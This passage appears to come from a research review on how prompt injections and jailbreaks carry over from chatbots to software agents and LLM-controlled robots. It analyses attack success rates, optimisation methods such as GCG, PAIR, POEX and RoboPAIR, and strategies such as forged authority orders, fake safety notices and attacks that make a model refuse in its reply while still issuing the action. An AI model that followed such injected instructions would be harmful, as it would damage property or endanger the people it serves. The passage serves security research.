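The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the web-agent benchmark by Korgul and colleagues, the asymmetry between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 still holds when the other four models are included as targets. On average, 82.5% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on another model, compared with 39.1% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

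The counts from that benchmark show that differences in overall success rates explain some of this asymmetry. Only 2.5% of all the rerun attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so almost any selection of attacks would have done badly there. It is more informative to look at how the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 did on other models. On Gemini 3 Pro, for example, at least 44% of them worked, compared with 16% of the full set. However, there were only 44 such attacks, and participants could adapt attacks that worked on one model for use on others, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

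Attacks may also transfer better than a 60% rate suggests, because many failed even when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally worked against. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 50% or more for these repeats on the Claude and GPT models, so the appropriate baseline for transfer is well below 100%.

Models whose attacks transfer well may not all be robust. In the web-agent benchmark, 56.7% of the injections that worked on Llama 4 Maverick also worked on GPT-5, about the same as the 56.2% for injections that worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Llama 4 Maverick's low attack success rate was probably due in part to its weakness at ordinary tasks. An injection that succeeds on an agent where few others do may transfer well even if that agent is just bad at its tasks, and the same could be true of robots.

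### Attackers that write a new injection each time

An attacker can also reuse a method for writing injections instead of reusing the injections themselves. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write injections. The model received the user's task, the content the agent would read and the attacker's goal. It wrote a group of injections and got a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure.

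The training compares the injections within a group, so the attacker learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. If each injection succeeds with probability s and a group contains K of them, the chance of a useful group is:

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

If each injection has a 0.1% chance of success, only about 1% of ten-injection groups would contain a success for the attacker to learn from. The untrained attacker almost never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, two recent OpenAI models, and training directly against them produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%.

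Yin and colleagues worked around this problem by training the attacker on GPT-5-nano first, then on Luna and finally on Terra. The choice of first model mattered a lot. After training on GPT-5-nano and then Luna, the attacker succeeded against Luna in 87.5% of test cases, given ten tries at each. When training started on GPT-4o-mini instead, the figure was 1.4%, which again suggests that what works on a weak model is of little use against a strong one.

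The researchers trained the attackers only on software-development tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark of injections against tool-using agents. They then tested the attackers, without further training, on AgentDojo, a benchmark whose 629 test cases cover office work, banking, travel and Slack messages.

| Target | Fixed template, AgentDojo | Trained attacker, AgentDyn | Trained attacker, AgentDojo | Trained attacker, AgentDojo, ten tries |
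|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | 66.3% | 41.7% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 18.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% |

On a single try, the attackers kept 63% of their success rate against Luna and 57% against Terra. These averages cover large differences between tasks. Against Terra, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 3.4% for office work and 57.1% for Slack.

The fixed template uses one generic wording, whereas the trained attacker is given the user's request and writes a new injection for each case. Access to the request doesn't explain the gap by itself, because the same attacker model had the same information before training and scored 0.0% on both targets. The trained attacker also succeeded against models it had not encountered in training. With ten tries, the attacker trained on Terra succeeded in 21.8% of AgentDyn cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 95.4% against DeepSeek V4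 Flash, and its success rates against four other models fell between these. The fixed template scored 0.0% on five of these six models and 3.6% on the sixth.

A trained attacker may work better against some models than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution when comparing models by their resistance to Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, because Gray Swan trained it against Claude models.

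### Is it the robot or the model?

A fixed template that scores 0.0% on a software agent can't score any lower on a robot. This makes recent robot results hard to interpret, because many current models resist old wordings wherever they run. Several other studies found the same gap between reused and adapted injections:

- *IterInject* (2026) attacked four recent models on InjecAgent. The starting injections succeeded in 19 of 992 cases, and revising them in response to the agent's behaviour raised this to 635.
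- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected injections from live websites and replayed them against browser agents. They worked on only a few percent of tasks, but on 78.79% on average once a program had revised them for the target.
- *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for less than 1% of attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public competitions. The same models still fell for new attacks that a group of cooperating agents had developed.

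Some current models are less resistant. Across 41,824 attack runs on 19 models, *INFUSE* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of injections still worked and that greater capability alone did not make a model robust.

Attack success rates can differ far more between models than they drop between settings. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested the same injections on five models generating compliance documents. The average attack success rate was 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Success also depended on the kind of injection. Attempts to override the model's instructions worked 30% of the time on GPT-4o and never on Claude Sonnet 5, but attempts to make the model falsify content worked 100% of the time on GPT-4o and 45% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.

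Suppose researchers compare a software agent that runs an old model with a robot that runs a new one. The ratio of their success rates combines two effects:

robot (new) / software (old) = [software (new) / software (old)] × [robot (new) / software (new)]

The first factor on the right is the effect of changing the model, and the second is the effect of moving to a robot. As an invented example, suppose the compliance injections worked 8% of the time on a robot directed by Claude Sonnet 5. That would be 86% lower than GPT-4o's 55.8% in software, but most of the drop would come from the change of model. Claude Sonnet 5's rate in software is 10.7%, so the model factor is 0.19 and the robot factor is 0.75, which means that moving to the robot would reduce the success rate by only a quarter.

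To separate the two effects, researchers need to run the same model with the same injections in both a software agent and a robot. The injections also have to work at least sometimes in software. Override attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 have a software success rate of zero, so the robot factor, which divides by that rate, can't be calculated. Researchers would learn nothing about embodiment if the robot also ignored every attempt.

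Using the same model isn't enough to measure transfer if the injections differ. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite attack success rates for GPT-4o of 0% on AlpacaFarm, a text benchmark, 20% on AgentDojo, and 22% on WASP, a benchmark for web agents. For the attacks from their own contest, they cite 58%. If injections succeeded 20% of the time against a robot directed by GPT-4o, that rate would be the same as on AgentDojo but about two thirds lower than in the contest.

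## Why fixed templates lose force in a robot's control loop

An injection can persuade the model that directs a robot and still achieve nothing. Suppose a notice on the counter tells the kitchen robot to break a mug. The robot first has to read the notice, which puts its words into the model's prompt. The model then has to adopt the words as an instruction, so that breaking the mug becomes part of its plan. Next it has to write a valid command, and finally the robot has to execute that command. Leaving accidental breakages aside, every success passes through all four stages, so the attack success rate (ASR) is a product of conditional probabilities:

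ASR = P(read) × P(adopted | read) × P(valid command | adopted) × P(executed | valid command)

In an invented case, the robot reads the notice in 95% of runs and the model adopts it in 60% of those. It then writes a valid command half the time, and the robot executes 80% of the valid commands:

0.95 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.228

The mug breaks in about 23% of runs. A study that counted adoption as success would report 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%.

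With a chatbot, the reply is often all the attacker wants, so the last two factors are close to 1. The same words could therefore succeed 57% of the time on a chatbot and 23% on a robot, even if both models adopted them equally often. An attacker would gain most from a notice that always led to a valid command, which would double the robot's ASR to 46%. A perfectly legible notice would raise it only to 24%.

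Factors from different studies don't combine reliably, because each applies only to the attacks that survived the previous stage. The model's reply also doesn't reliably show whether it adopted an instruction. The jailbreak study *BADROBOT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that models could apologise and refuse in the reply field while writing the refused movement into the action field.

### Text that never reaches the model

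An injection has no effect if the agent finishes its task before encountering it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes a software agent whose user asked about the week's meetings. The agent emailed the attacker's address when the injection was in the calendar tool's output, but not when it was in the output of a contact-lookup tool, because it answered from the calendar and never looked up any contacts. Similarly, a kitchen robot looking for bread will not see a notice in the second cupboard if it finds the bread in the first.

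Long templates are also harder to use on robots that take spoken commands. Many public chatbot jailbreaks are several paragraphs long, but Zhang and colleagues advise attackers to keep spoken jailbreaks short, because a natural pause between sentences can make the robot respond before the speaker has finished.

Prompt injections can work despite severe transcription errors. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested a simulated wheeled robot that drives to zone A or zone B according to text it receives from its camera or microphone. In one test, speech recognition garbled an injection that relied on forged chat-format markers, with a word error rate of 92%. The attack still worked in 29 of 30 runs, and the one failure was a timeout. The typed version of this template worked in only 61 of 100 runs on the same model. The transcription lost the letter naming the legitimate zone, leaving the attacker's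 zone as the only complete destination, which may explain the higher success rate.

Text recognition also preserved the injections in all of Dorzhiev's test images, including a blurred one. But the images were computer-generated strips of text, which are much easier to read than a sign photographed from across a room.

A long task could also weaken an injection. The robot's prompt fills up with observations, past actions and subtasks, and some systems shorten this record to make it fit, which might remove the attacker's words. Neither Dorzhiev nor Nagaraja and colleagues varied the length of the record, so their results don't show how much a longer record weakens an injection.

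### A hundred chatbot jailbreaks on a robot

The most direct evidence that chatbot attacks work less well on robots comes from an appendix to *BADROBOT*. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and prompt-sharing websites, sorted them into five classes of 20, and combined them with their own set of harmful requests for physical actions. They tested these on a prototype system in which a language model, apparently GPT-4-turbo, receives instructions, chooses actions from a predefined pool, and returns both a reply and a list of actions in a fixed data format.

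They measured the Manipulate Success Rate (MSR), the rate at which a prompt leads to malicious actions. The plain harmful request, with no jailbreak, had an MSR of 0.25. Every class of jailbreak did worse:

| Class | What the prompt changes | MSR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | nothing | 0.25 |
| Virtual AI simulation | makes the model imitate a different or unrestricted AI | 0.14 |
| Disguised intent | presents the request as research or a joke | 0.10 |
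| Hybrid strategies | combines several of these methods | 0.07 |
| Role play | gives the model a character or a fictional setting | 0.03 |
| Structured response | dictates the form of the reply, such as a translation or a program | 0.01 |

Zhang and colleagues report drops of 0.09 to 0.24. The smallest should be 0.11 according to the table (0.25 minus 0.14), but the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

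One explanation for the failures is that the jailbreaks conflict with the system prompt, which tells the model that it is a robot, lists its actions and fixes its output format. A jailbreak that assigns another role or format contradicts those instructions. When a jailbreak did succeed, the model tended to disregard the system prompt altogether, so the attacker got past the refusal but could no longer properly control the robot through the model's output.

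The ranking partly supports this explanation. Prompts that dictate a format did worst, and prompts that assign a character did second worst. But virtual AI simulation did best of the five, even though it also assigns a new role. Disguised intent doesn't have to change the role or the format, yet its MSR was 60% below that of the plain request.

Alternatively, the model may have learned to recognise well-known jailbreaks, which would make it more likely to refuse a request wrapped in one, whether it was running a chatbot or a robot. Zhang and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't run the same 100 prompts on the same model in an ordinary chat. They also don't report how many failures were refusals and how many were compliant replies without a usable action. The experiment therefore shows that these prompts worked badly on this robot, but not how much less effective they were than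 on a chatbot.

In the AGENTSAFE benchmark, chatbot jailbreaks made one model refuse less often but also produce fewer valid plans, which is what a conflict of role and format would cause. Both studies tested jailbreaks, though, and the role conflict might be milder for an injection that only asks for one more household action.

Zhang and colleagues then wrote three attacks for robots, and on GPT-4-turbo these had MSRs of 0.83, 0.66 and 0.65:

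- The first attack sets up a fictional scene but keeps the model in its role as a robot.
- The second insists on a complete action in the required format, so that the model can refuse only in its reply.
- The third describes a harmful act as a series of ordinary movements.

The second attack turns the fixed output format, an obstacle to the public jailbreaks, to the attacker's advantage.

### Commands the robot doesn't have

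A robot with a fixed set of commands can't act on a goal that has no corresponding command. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), the study that introduced RoboPAIR, found that prompts generated to attack chatbots often requested information, such as a tutorial, whereas an attack on a robot needs executable code. Even when such a prompt elicited code, it might call a function missing from the robot's software.

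How strictly the vocabulary filters an attack depends on what the system does with an unknown command. Some systems reject it, but others look for the closest match. *Dobby* (2023) describes a service robot directed by GPT-4, which writes its plan as free text. The software compares the meaning of each step with the titles of the available actions and picks the most similar one. A loosely worded command can therefore still match an action, whether it came from the user or an attacker. GPT-4 occasionally proposed actions that had no counterpart on the list.

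AGENTSAFE (Liu et al.) used a language model as an adapter that matched the objects the agent mentioned to objects in the simulator and translated each planned step into basic actions. An adapter like this removes part of the obstacle that a generic injection would face on a stricter robot.

A fixed template can work very well if the robot already has a command for what the attacker wants. Dorzhiev's robot had commands for both zones, and the attacker only wanted it to choose the wrong one. He tried three templates on five models, with 100 runs per combination. The templates were an explicit override, a line break followed by a forged system message, and forged chat-format markers. Ten of the 15 combinations succeeded in every run, and the average attack success rate was 83.5%.

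Since almost nothing could go wrong after adoption, these rates mostly measure adoption. They also depended heavily on the model. Llama-3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B ignored the explicit override in all 100 runs but followed the other two templates every time. It is easy to mistake such differences between models for an effect of embodiment.

Dorzhiev's setting was also unusually favourable to the attacker because the robot took its legitimate destination from the same text field that carried the injection, so it was reasonable for the model to treat that text as an instruction. A robot that receives its task from its owner and only happens to see a label gives the label less weight as an instruction.

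### Missing objects, failed movements and new plans

A valid command can still fail because a mug is out of reach, the gripper is full or a door is closed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks on a simulated household robot produced the intended hazard. GPT-4o directed the robot, which had 17 skills, and the tests used 300 unsafe instructions. With no safety filter, the three *BADROBOT* attacks, which were written for robots, produced the hazard in only 32%, 48% and 55% of runs.

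In another test by Wang and colleagues, a safety filter let through 67% of the instructions that described harm as ordinary movements, but only 25% of the full set ended in the hazard. If the blocked instructions never caused harm, about 37% of those that passed the filter did. The other 63% include refusals, unworkable plans and failed actions, which the paper doesn't separate. A filter's bypass rate is therefore a poor estimate of physical risk.

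Execution doesn't always lower an attack's success rate much. Zhang and colleagues also tried their three attacks on a physical robot arm, with 35 requests per attack. The arm carried out the malicious action in 69% of cases on average, compared with 71% without a physical robot. It worked at a tabletop with objects already in reach, so it had little to search for and few obstacles.

An attack is also harder to sustain when the robot makes a new plan after every observation. If an injection calls for several dependent actions, the model has to follow it at each step, while the user's task stays in the prompt as a competing instruction. If the model kept to the attacker's goal with an independent probability of 80% per step, it would complete a two-step goal 64% of the time and a four-step goal 41% of the time. But replanning can also help the attacker, because a notice that stays in view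 may work at a later step after failing at an earlier one.

### Five injections in one simulated kitchen

Nagaraja and colleagues tested actual prompt injections at several of these stages. They ran LLaMAR, the kitchen system described earlier, on GPT-4o-mini and wrote five kinds of injection, delivering each one either in the task instruction or among the robot's observations.

Most of the injections were instructions to break a mug and an egg. The exception, called task corruption, combined a claim that the fridge was faulty with an instruction to put the groceries in the bin. The ASR in this study is the share of the attacker's steps that the robot completed, so 50% can mean the robot broke one of the two objects in every run. "Returned to task" is the share of robots that performed at least one useful action after first deviating.

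| How the text presents the attacker's goal | ASR, observations | ASR, task | User's task completed | Returned to task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 20% | 50% | 7 of 10 | 40% |
| Order from a system authority | 50% | 50% | 0 of 10 | 20% |
| Safety notice with a plausible reason | 70% | 60% | 2 of 10 | 100% |
| Commands in the simulator's style | 70% | 60% | 3 of 10 | 80% |
| Fault that makes the fridge unusable | 20% | 0% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

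Without an attack, the robot also completed this task in 7 of 10 runs, so the plain instruction didn't lower the completion rate. It was also a weak hijack when placed among the observations, with an ASR of 20%. The same wording did better inside the task instruction, which suggests that the model gave some weight to where the text came from. For the two strongest strategies, the two channels differ by only one object out of ten.

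These results don't support the idea that fixed wordings always fail on robots. But all five injections had goals that suited this kitchen, and the simulator has a command for breaking objects. The robot could perform the attacker's steps for every kind of text in the table except the fifth. The injections also didn't have to change the model's role or output format.

The rates are also imprecise. Each combination of injection and channel had only five runs, and with five successes in five runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is 57–100%. One of Dorzhiev's attacks succeeded every time when he ran it five times, but its success rate over 100 runs was 61%. An attack with a true rate of 61% would succeed five times in a row about 8% of the time.

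### Where the kitchen attacks lost force

Nagaraja and colleagues found an average gap of only two percentage points between the steps the robot attempted and the steps it completed. They conclude that the execution pipeline provided almost no accidental defence. This is evidence that attacks don't lose much effectiveness at execution, at least in a simulator where one command reliably breaks a mug.

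However, the comparison doesn't count failures that occur before an attempt. The median first deviation under the order from a system authority came between the start and the first step. The robot had explored so little of the kitchen by then that it couldn't locate the second object, and it completed only half of the attacker's goal. It never attempted the other half, so this failure doesn't appear in the gap between attempts and completions. The safety notice took effect later, at a median of step 6, when the robot had seen more of the kitchen.

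The user's task can give the robot the missing knowledge. When the task was to slice four foods, the same order from a system authority had an ASR of 90%, because looking for the foods took the robot past the egg. Without an attack, the robot completed this slicing task in only 20% of runs and a third task, moving tableware to the fridge, in 40%. The researchers dropped two further tasks because the robot almost never completed them even without an attack.

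A longer goal was harder to achieve. In a second set of runs, three of the injections told the robot to pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door. The average ASR fell from 63% for the two-step goal to 15% for this one when the text was among the observations, but only from 57% to 45% when it was in the task instruction. Matching the robot's format didn't prevent the larger drop. Commands in the simulator's style fell from 70% to 5% among the observations, while they stayed at 60% in the task instruction.

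Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the Planner. They say it adds text from the task instruction to its list of subtasks, while an injected observation reaches only the Actor. But they also describe the Planner as reading observations, and in a later experiment it turned an injected observation into subtasks. Every module that reads the task field may simply give it more weight.

Robots that recovered didn't always finish the user's task. After a safety notice, every robot returned to work, but only 2 of 10 finished. In the tableware task, the mug was also one of the items the robot had to move. The robot broke the mug in 19 of 20 attacked runs, always before putting it in the fridge, and could then complete at most two thirds of the task.

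### A robot that does neither task

The claim that the fridge was faulty produced a different kind of failure. In 9 of 10 runs, the robot abandoned the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal. It treated the fridge as unusable but failed to put the groceries in the bin instead. In one run it tried to, but the simulator rejected the action because a physical precondition wasn't met, such as holding the object or being close enough.

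This attack mostly failed by the four-stage formula. It rarely progressed from adoption to execution, and its ASR was 10% across the two channels. But it harmed the owner as much as any of the other attacks, because no groceries reached the fridge in any run, compared with 77% of the items in clean runs. The false statement about the fridge was enough to stop the robot, even though the attached instruction had little effect.

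An attacker can also aim for this outcome. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an attack by Steinberg and Gal that uses short spoken messages resembling safety warnings, which cause the robot's own safety reasoning to stall the task. Such an attack doesn't need a command from the robot's vocabulary, so the losses at the third and fourth stages don't protect against it.

### When several robots share a prompt

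LLaMAR can direct several robots at once, and by default the Actor chooses all their actions in a single call to the model. An injection can therefore also reach a robot through another robot's observations. When Nagaraja and colleagues put the safety notice only among the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out at least one of the attacker's actions in all five runs. The first robot never carried out any of the attacker's actions when the notice was only among the second robot's observations.

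The paper attributes the asymmetry to the order of the prompt, arguing that the model has already chosen the first robot's action when it reaches the second robot's observations. This is doubtful, because a language model normally processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. The model may instead have tended to assign extra work to the robot listed last. When only the first robot's observations contained the notice, the second robot performed most of the attacker's actions, while the first mostly carried on with the groceries.

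Giving each robot its own call to the Actor stopped this spread. The second robot followed the notice in 60% of a new set of five runs with the shared call, and in none with separate calls. The earlier figure with the shared call was 100%, which is another sign of how much results from five runs can vary. The first robot still followed the notice in its own observations, so separate calls reduced the team's ASR only from 90% to 50%.

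The researchers then tried to reach the second robot through the subtask list and the memory the robots still shared. Eleven revised injections, each tested in a single run, failed to make it perform the attacker's action. Seven got the Planner to write subtasks for the attacker, but the second robot kept to the user's original instruction. A twelfth injection presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food the robot was carrying. In four of five runs, the robot repeated this justification in its written reasoning while putting the groceries away as asked. It broke the egg in one run, after it had finished the user's task and still had steps left.

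## Why optimisation methods built for chatbots need a different objective

Nagaraja and colleagues wrote their kitchen injections by hand. A program can also search for attacks by repeatedly changing the wording to raise or lower a number, called the objective. The attacks it finds depend on that objective. Researchers built GCG and PAIR, two widely used search methods, to make chatbots produce forbidden text, so the objectives of both methods measure progress towards that goal, not towards making a robot move.

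### GCG: the probability of an opening phrase

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient. The attacker leaves a harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that the program can change. The aim is to make the model's reply open with a phrase that agrees and repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to break the mug". The program minimises

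L = −log p(target phrase | request + suffix)

The probability of the phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

In each round, the program uses the gradient of L to estimate which single-token substitutions in the suffix would lower L. These estimates are rough, so the program draws a random batch of the promising substitutions, runs the model on each and keeps the one that gives the lowest L. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so attackers who don't have them must optimise the suffix on an open model and hope that it transfers to the target.

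Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of the model's answer because a model that has started to agree will probably continue. They didn't target a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and a suffix fitted to one of them wouldn't suit other requests. They also recognised that if the target were only the word "sure", the suffix could change the subject to something harmless and the model would agree to that instead. Repeating the request in the target phrase makes this less likely.

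Suffixes optimised on open models using the shortcut succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude.

### PAIR: a judge's score

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, used language models to search for jailbreak prompts. In their method, PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply contains the forbidden content. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and tries again. PAIR needs no access to the target's weights. On the models it jailbroke, it took an average of 10 to 56 queries per success, compared with about 256,000 for GCG.

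PAIR's prompts often transfer better than GCG's, which Chao and colleagues think is mainly because PAIR's are readable. Of the prompts that worked on the open model Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's and 4% of GCG's also worked on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, GCG did slightly better, at 57% to PAIR's 52%.

Even with chatbots, it is difficult to judge whether an attack has succeeded. Studies that use GCG often check replies against a list of phrases. In the version that *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) prints, an attack succeeds if the reply contains none of 29 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. GCG's phrase-based judge counted 23% of the failures as successes and missed 16% of the successes. Llama Guard, the classifier they chose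 for PAIR, counted only 7% of the failures as successes but missed 47% of the successes.

### Agreement is not a command

Checking a model's response against a list of refusal phrases can misjudge whether an attack on a robot worked. If a kitchen robot's model answered a harmful request with an unrelated poem, the attack would count as a success because the poem contained no refusal. The check would also miss a successful attack if the model apologised but still issued the harmful command, as in the *BADROBOT* study.

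In the four-stage product from the previous section, GCG and PAIR raise the chance that the model adopts the request. Their objectives don't measure whether the model writes a valid command, whether the robot can execute it, or whether it would cause harm in the scene. As *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* points out, a command to walk forward is harmful only if somebody is in the way. The search may even make a usable plan less likely, because it keeps the highest-scoring wording regardless of its effect on the plan.

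Three studies from 2024 adapted these methods to robots. *Exploring the Robustness of Decision-Level Through Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Embodied Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *POEX* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) both build on GCG. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* builds on PAIR, and its method is called RoboPAIR. The table lists the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues as EIRAD, the name of its dataset.

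| Study | What the search aims for | What counts as success | Result | Chatbot method on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIRAD | The attacker's task, starting from its keywords | A step in the plan resembles the attacker's task | 72–97% for harmless tasks, 22–92% for harmful ones | GCG, judged by the same criterion: 32–97% and 2–82% |
| POEX | The name of a robot function, plus a high score for executability | The plan would carry out the harmful instruction | 31–79% | GCG, already adapted to robots: 10–26% |
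| RoboPAIR | Harmful code whose functions the robot has | A harmful plan or action, depending on the robot | 100% | PAIR: 14–49% |

The ranges cover different models or robots. These success rates are out of date, since the studies attacked older models such as Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo. They are still useful for comparing objectives, because each study tried the old and new methods on the same models.

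### EIRAD: starting from the attacker's task

The EIRAD dataset contains 1,000 test cases based on 100 images of simulated rooms. In half of them, the user gives the robot an ordinary task, such as passing a chair, and the attacker's suffix is meant to make the model plan a specific, unrelated task. The attacker's task is harmless in 450 of these 500 cases. EIRAD is therefore closer to prompt injection than the other two studies, which test jailbreaks.

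GCG normally starts with a row of exclamation marks. Liu, Chen and colleagues noticed that successful suffixes often contained words from the attacker's task, so they replaced some of the exclamation marks with these words. They also replaced the phrase list with a program that splits the plan into steps, compares the meaning of each step with the attacker's task, and records a success if the closest step is similar enough.

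The GCG baseline was modified to use the same success criterion as the version with keywords, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of the keywords. On TaPA, a model fine-tuned for household planning, the keywords raised the success rate for harmless tasks from 32% to 72%. On Llama-2-chat, both versions reached 97%, but the keywords cut the average search from 142 rounds to 60. GCG's search procedure can evidently work on robot planners if the objective describes a robot task.

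AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts, scored 0% on all three models in the study. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain that AutoDAN is designed to get past a refusal and is poor at producing one specified task.

Comparing steps by similarity is better than checking for refusals, but it still accepts plans that miss the goal. In one example, the attacker wants the robot to open the toaster and put the toaster on the table. GCG's phrase list accepted a plan to open the "toaster directory" and click on the toast, which treats the toaster as a computer folder. The new criterion accepted a more sensible plan to open the toaster and put the toast on the table, but this moves the toast instead of the toaster.

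Human judges also assessed whether the plans from successful attacks could be executed in the scene. With the keywords, they judged 72% to 95% of these plans executable, depending on the model and the kind of task. For harmful tasks on TaPA, 22% of attacks succeeded and 72% of the resulting plans were judged executable, so about 16% of all attempts met both criteria. The judges assessed written plans, and an actual robot might do worse.

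### POEX: scoring the plan

Lu and colleagues first gave 136 harmful instructions to 19 models directing a simulated robot arm. On average, the models refused about 20% of the instructions but produced a working plan for only about 40%. GPT-4o refused 5% and produced a working plan for 45%, even though it managed 91% of harmless tasks.

The instructions in this experiment were plain requests with no jailbreak, so the results can't show that traditional jailbreaks don't apply directly to robots, as Lu and colleagues conclude. They do show that the absence of a refusal is little evidence of whether a robot could act. The models refused so rarely that a jailbreak would have had few refusals to overcome. For the later tests, the researchers added safety rules to the system prompt, which made most of the models refuse far more often.

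POEX then searches for a suffix with a low value of

α · L_ref + β · (1 − Q/4)

L_ref is low when the model is likely to start its output with the name of one of the robot's functions. Q is a score from 0 to 4 from a language model that the researchers fine-tuned on about 5,500 labelled plans. A plan scores 1 if it calls non-existent functions, 2 if it is valid but illogical (for example, if it closes the gripper before reaching the object), and 3 or 4 if it would complete the task. The weights α and β balance L_ref and Q. The program uses the gradient of L_ref to propose replacement words, and Q then helps determine which candidate it keeps. The suffix must contain only pronounceable words so that an attacker can speak it to the robot.

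These are the averages for the three models on which Lu and colleagues compared the methods, all with the safety rules in place:

| Attack | Not refused | Executable harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 18% | 9% |
| Adapted GCG | 80% | 18% |
| Adapted AutoDAN | 94% | 11% |
| POEX | 80% | 48% |

The clearest evidence that the objective matters is that GCG and POEX got past the model's refusals equally often, but POEX produced more than twice as many executable plans. AutoDAN got past refusals most often but produced the fewest executable plans of the three. (It appears to be a different method from the AutoDAN in the EIRAD study.) On Mistral-7B, adapted GCG raised the share of instructions the model didn't refuse from 11% to 69%, but the share of executable plans only from 7% to 10%.

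The comparison has two limitations. Success depends on the same 0–4 scale that POEX optimises, which may favour POEX. Lu and colleagues had also already adapted the baseline chatbot attacks to robots. They report no result for unmodified GCG, so the table can't show how much success an attacker would lose by using it.

The researchers also spoke five harmful instructions with suffixes to a physical robot arm directed by GPT-4-Turbo. The arm carried them out in 27 of 50 trials. Most failures happened because the gripper missed an object or the system misidentified it, and rewording the suffix is unlikely to fix either problem.

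### RoboPAIR: checking the robot's commands

RoboPAIR keeps PAIR's attacker, target and judge. The attacker model also receives the robot's list of functions and examples of harmful actions, and the judge's score also depends on whether the reply contains code. Another language model, the syntax checker, scores whether the robot has the functions used in the reply. The search ends when both the judge and the checker give the maximum score, or after ten rounds.

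The study tested seven harmful actions on each of three systems, with five trials per action. An attack on Dolphins, a driving model from NVIDIA, counted as successful if the model produced a harmful plan. The Jackal, a wheeled robot directed by GPT-4o, had to execute actions that served the harmful goal, and the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, had to physically perform the harmful action. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials on each system, while PAIR succeeded in 9 on Dolphins, 5 on the Jackal and 17 on the Go2.

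*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* attributes PAIR's poor result on the Jackal to misuse of the robot's functions. All five of its successes there were for covert surveillance. This may be because looking for people and reporting on them is closer to the requests for information that PAIR was designed to produce.

It isn't clear how much the syntax checker contributed, because RoboPAIR also changed the attacker model's instructions. On Dolphins, the first prompt usually worked, before the checker's feedback could have improved it. Knowing the robot's functions from the start may matter more than having them checked afterwards.

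Surprisingly, a fixed, hand-written template easily beat PAIR, with 33, 30 and 31 successes out of 35 on the three systems. So these robots were quite vulnerable to chatbot-style wording, and the weakness was in the automated search. This is possibly because the template left the original command intact, including concrete movements such as walking forward and sitting down. PAIR often turned the command into a story, and the model could respond to the story without producing a usable action. The paper raises the question of whether automated attacks are needed at all against robots that refuse so little.

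The public jailbreak templates in the *BADROBOT* study did worse than a plain request, so keeping the command intact can't be the whole explanation. How well the template fits the robot's role and output format probably matters too.

### Image attacks that change too much

Attacks on images face a similar problem. *AdvEDM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied small pixel changes that make a vision-language model misperceive a scene. These attacks contain no text and are not prompt injections, but they also have to produce a decision that the machine can use.

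Earlier attacks typically push the model's internal representation of the whole image away from the original. A driving model might then interpret a road as a plate of fruit. Because its system prompt still describes a driving task, the model detects a mismatch between the scene and the task and gives no driving decision, so the attack doesn't steer the car.

AdvEDM changes one object and tries to keep everything else the same. One version removes an object, such as a truck ahead, and the other adds one, such as a pedestrian. The objective has three parts. The first changes the representation of the whole image, the second changes the patches where the object is or should appear, and the third keeps the remaining patches close to the original. The model then reasons normally about the rest of the road and makes a valid but wrong decision.

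| Task | Earlier attacks | AdvEDM |
|---|---|---|
| Describing an image | 74–85% | 70–77% |
| Driving decisions | 14–20% | 72–81% |

These are average success rates across the models tested, and the driving results cover two datasets. The earlier attacks were slightly better at changing the model's text output about an image, but far worse at changing what a car would do. AdvEDM also succeeded 65–69% of the time on a robot-arm task.

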